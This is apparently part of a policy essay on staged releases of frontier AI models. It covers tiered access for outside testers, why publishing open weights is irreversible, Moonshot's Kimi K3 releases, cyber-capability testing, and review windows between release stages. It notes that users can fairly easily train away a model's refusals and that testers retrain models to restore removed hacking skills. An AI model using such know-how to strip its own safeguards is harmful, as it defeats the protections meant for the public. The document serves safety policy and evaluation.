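- **Specialized Access** covers attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software. The US government takes part in each review, and there is no target date.

A small testing firm can qualify for the middle level if it has been in business for a year, has two certified testers and can show recent work. Independent researchers and small firms can therefore now qualify for access, but some incumbents keep an advantage. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members straight to the top level, while a new applicant has to show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic makes the final decision and can withdraw access whenever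 it sees activity that violates its policies.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed letting a neutral board choose who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place for publishing embarrassing results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run work like Project Glasswing. Such a board could start from the October criteria, but it would need the right to see the applications and overrule the company.

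### Why open weights allow only one last stage

Nobody can recall published weights, so a company can stage a model's release only until it publishes them. OpenAI could release GPT-2 publicly in four stages only because it had four sizes of the model, and each of those releases was irreversible.

The Chinese company Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 briefly before releasing its weights. It put the model on its own services on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that the weights arrived as promised, with a restrictive licence. The licence gives Moonshot grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but it won't stop a criminal.

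Before K3's weights were released, CAISI and the UK institute tested whether the model could carry out a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network. It succeeded in one of ten attempts after the testers gave it initial access, TechInformed reports. The Decoder quotes the UK institute as calling the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

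Moonshot repeated this pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. The weights became public on 4 November (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), so Moonshot had 12 days in which it could have cancelled publishing them.

Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This makes more sense for open weights than relying on refusals, because a user can train a model to stop refusing fairly easily but has to teach it knowledge it never had. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro still kept

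(81 − 33) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 83%

of the improvement. Removing the material helped somewhat, but it left a far more capable hacker than the one it replaced. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, and a developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product. Someone with the weights could also train K3.1 Pro on attack material that Moonshot left out.

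A hosted model's abilities can end up in an open model even if its developer never publishes the weights. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder thought the K3 test results gave the allegation some support, but they don't prove it. If the allegation is true, withdrawing Fable would not remove the abilities already in K3's weights.

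### A review at each step

OpenAI has argued for staging since GPT-2. In August 2019 it predicted that staged release and sharing models with partners would together be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says OpenAI hoped staging would give time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The company later argued for iterative deployment, adding that frequent small changes are easier to test and correct than rare large ones.

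The early partners' results support this argument, and so does the biology update to Fable 5, since no laboratory could have predicted every harmless question that would trigger the classifier. But each stage shows only how the people in it use the model. Project Glasswing's partners weren't trying to misuse Mythos Preview, so their work couldn't show whether Fable 5's safeguards would stop people who tried to misuse Fable 5.

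Even a perfect record among partners would be weak evidence about the public. If none of n users misuses a model, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate of misuse at about 3 ÷ n. For 200 partners that is

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%,

or 1.5 million people among 100 million customers. The rule also assumes that the partners resemble the public, which vetted security teams don't.

Testers therefore need to do another review before each step, but they don't have to repeat every check. If a company only adds more partners of the same kind, testers can check the vetting and the security of the new accounts in a few days. A general release depends on new safeguards, so testers have to attack those. If the model itself has changed, they need to measure its abilities again. Before a company publishes weights, testers should do all of this and also try to restore whatever the developer removed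 by retraining the model.

The June order puts its review window before the partner stage and has none between the partner stage and public release. Officials can see early what a model can do, but the safeguards for public release may not exist yet when they review it. Anthropic was still working on Fable 5's safeguards nearly two months after partners got Mythos Preview.

Reviewing a model in several windows needn't delay its public release more than one long window would. Suppose testers need ten working days to measure Heron's abilities and 20 to attack its public safeguards. If Northlight waits for all the tests, everyone gets Heron on day 31. If it stages the release, the security firms and the hospital can start on day 11 while the testers attack the safeguards, and the public still gets Heron on day 31. If those tests take ten days longer than planned, only the public has to wait.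 That makes a hold before general release much less disruptive than a hold on everyone. But Northlight has to have the safeguards ready by day 11, and if it changes the model during the partner stage, testers will have to repeat some of the first ten days' work.
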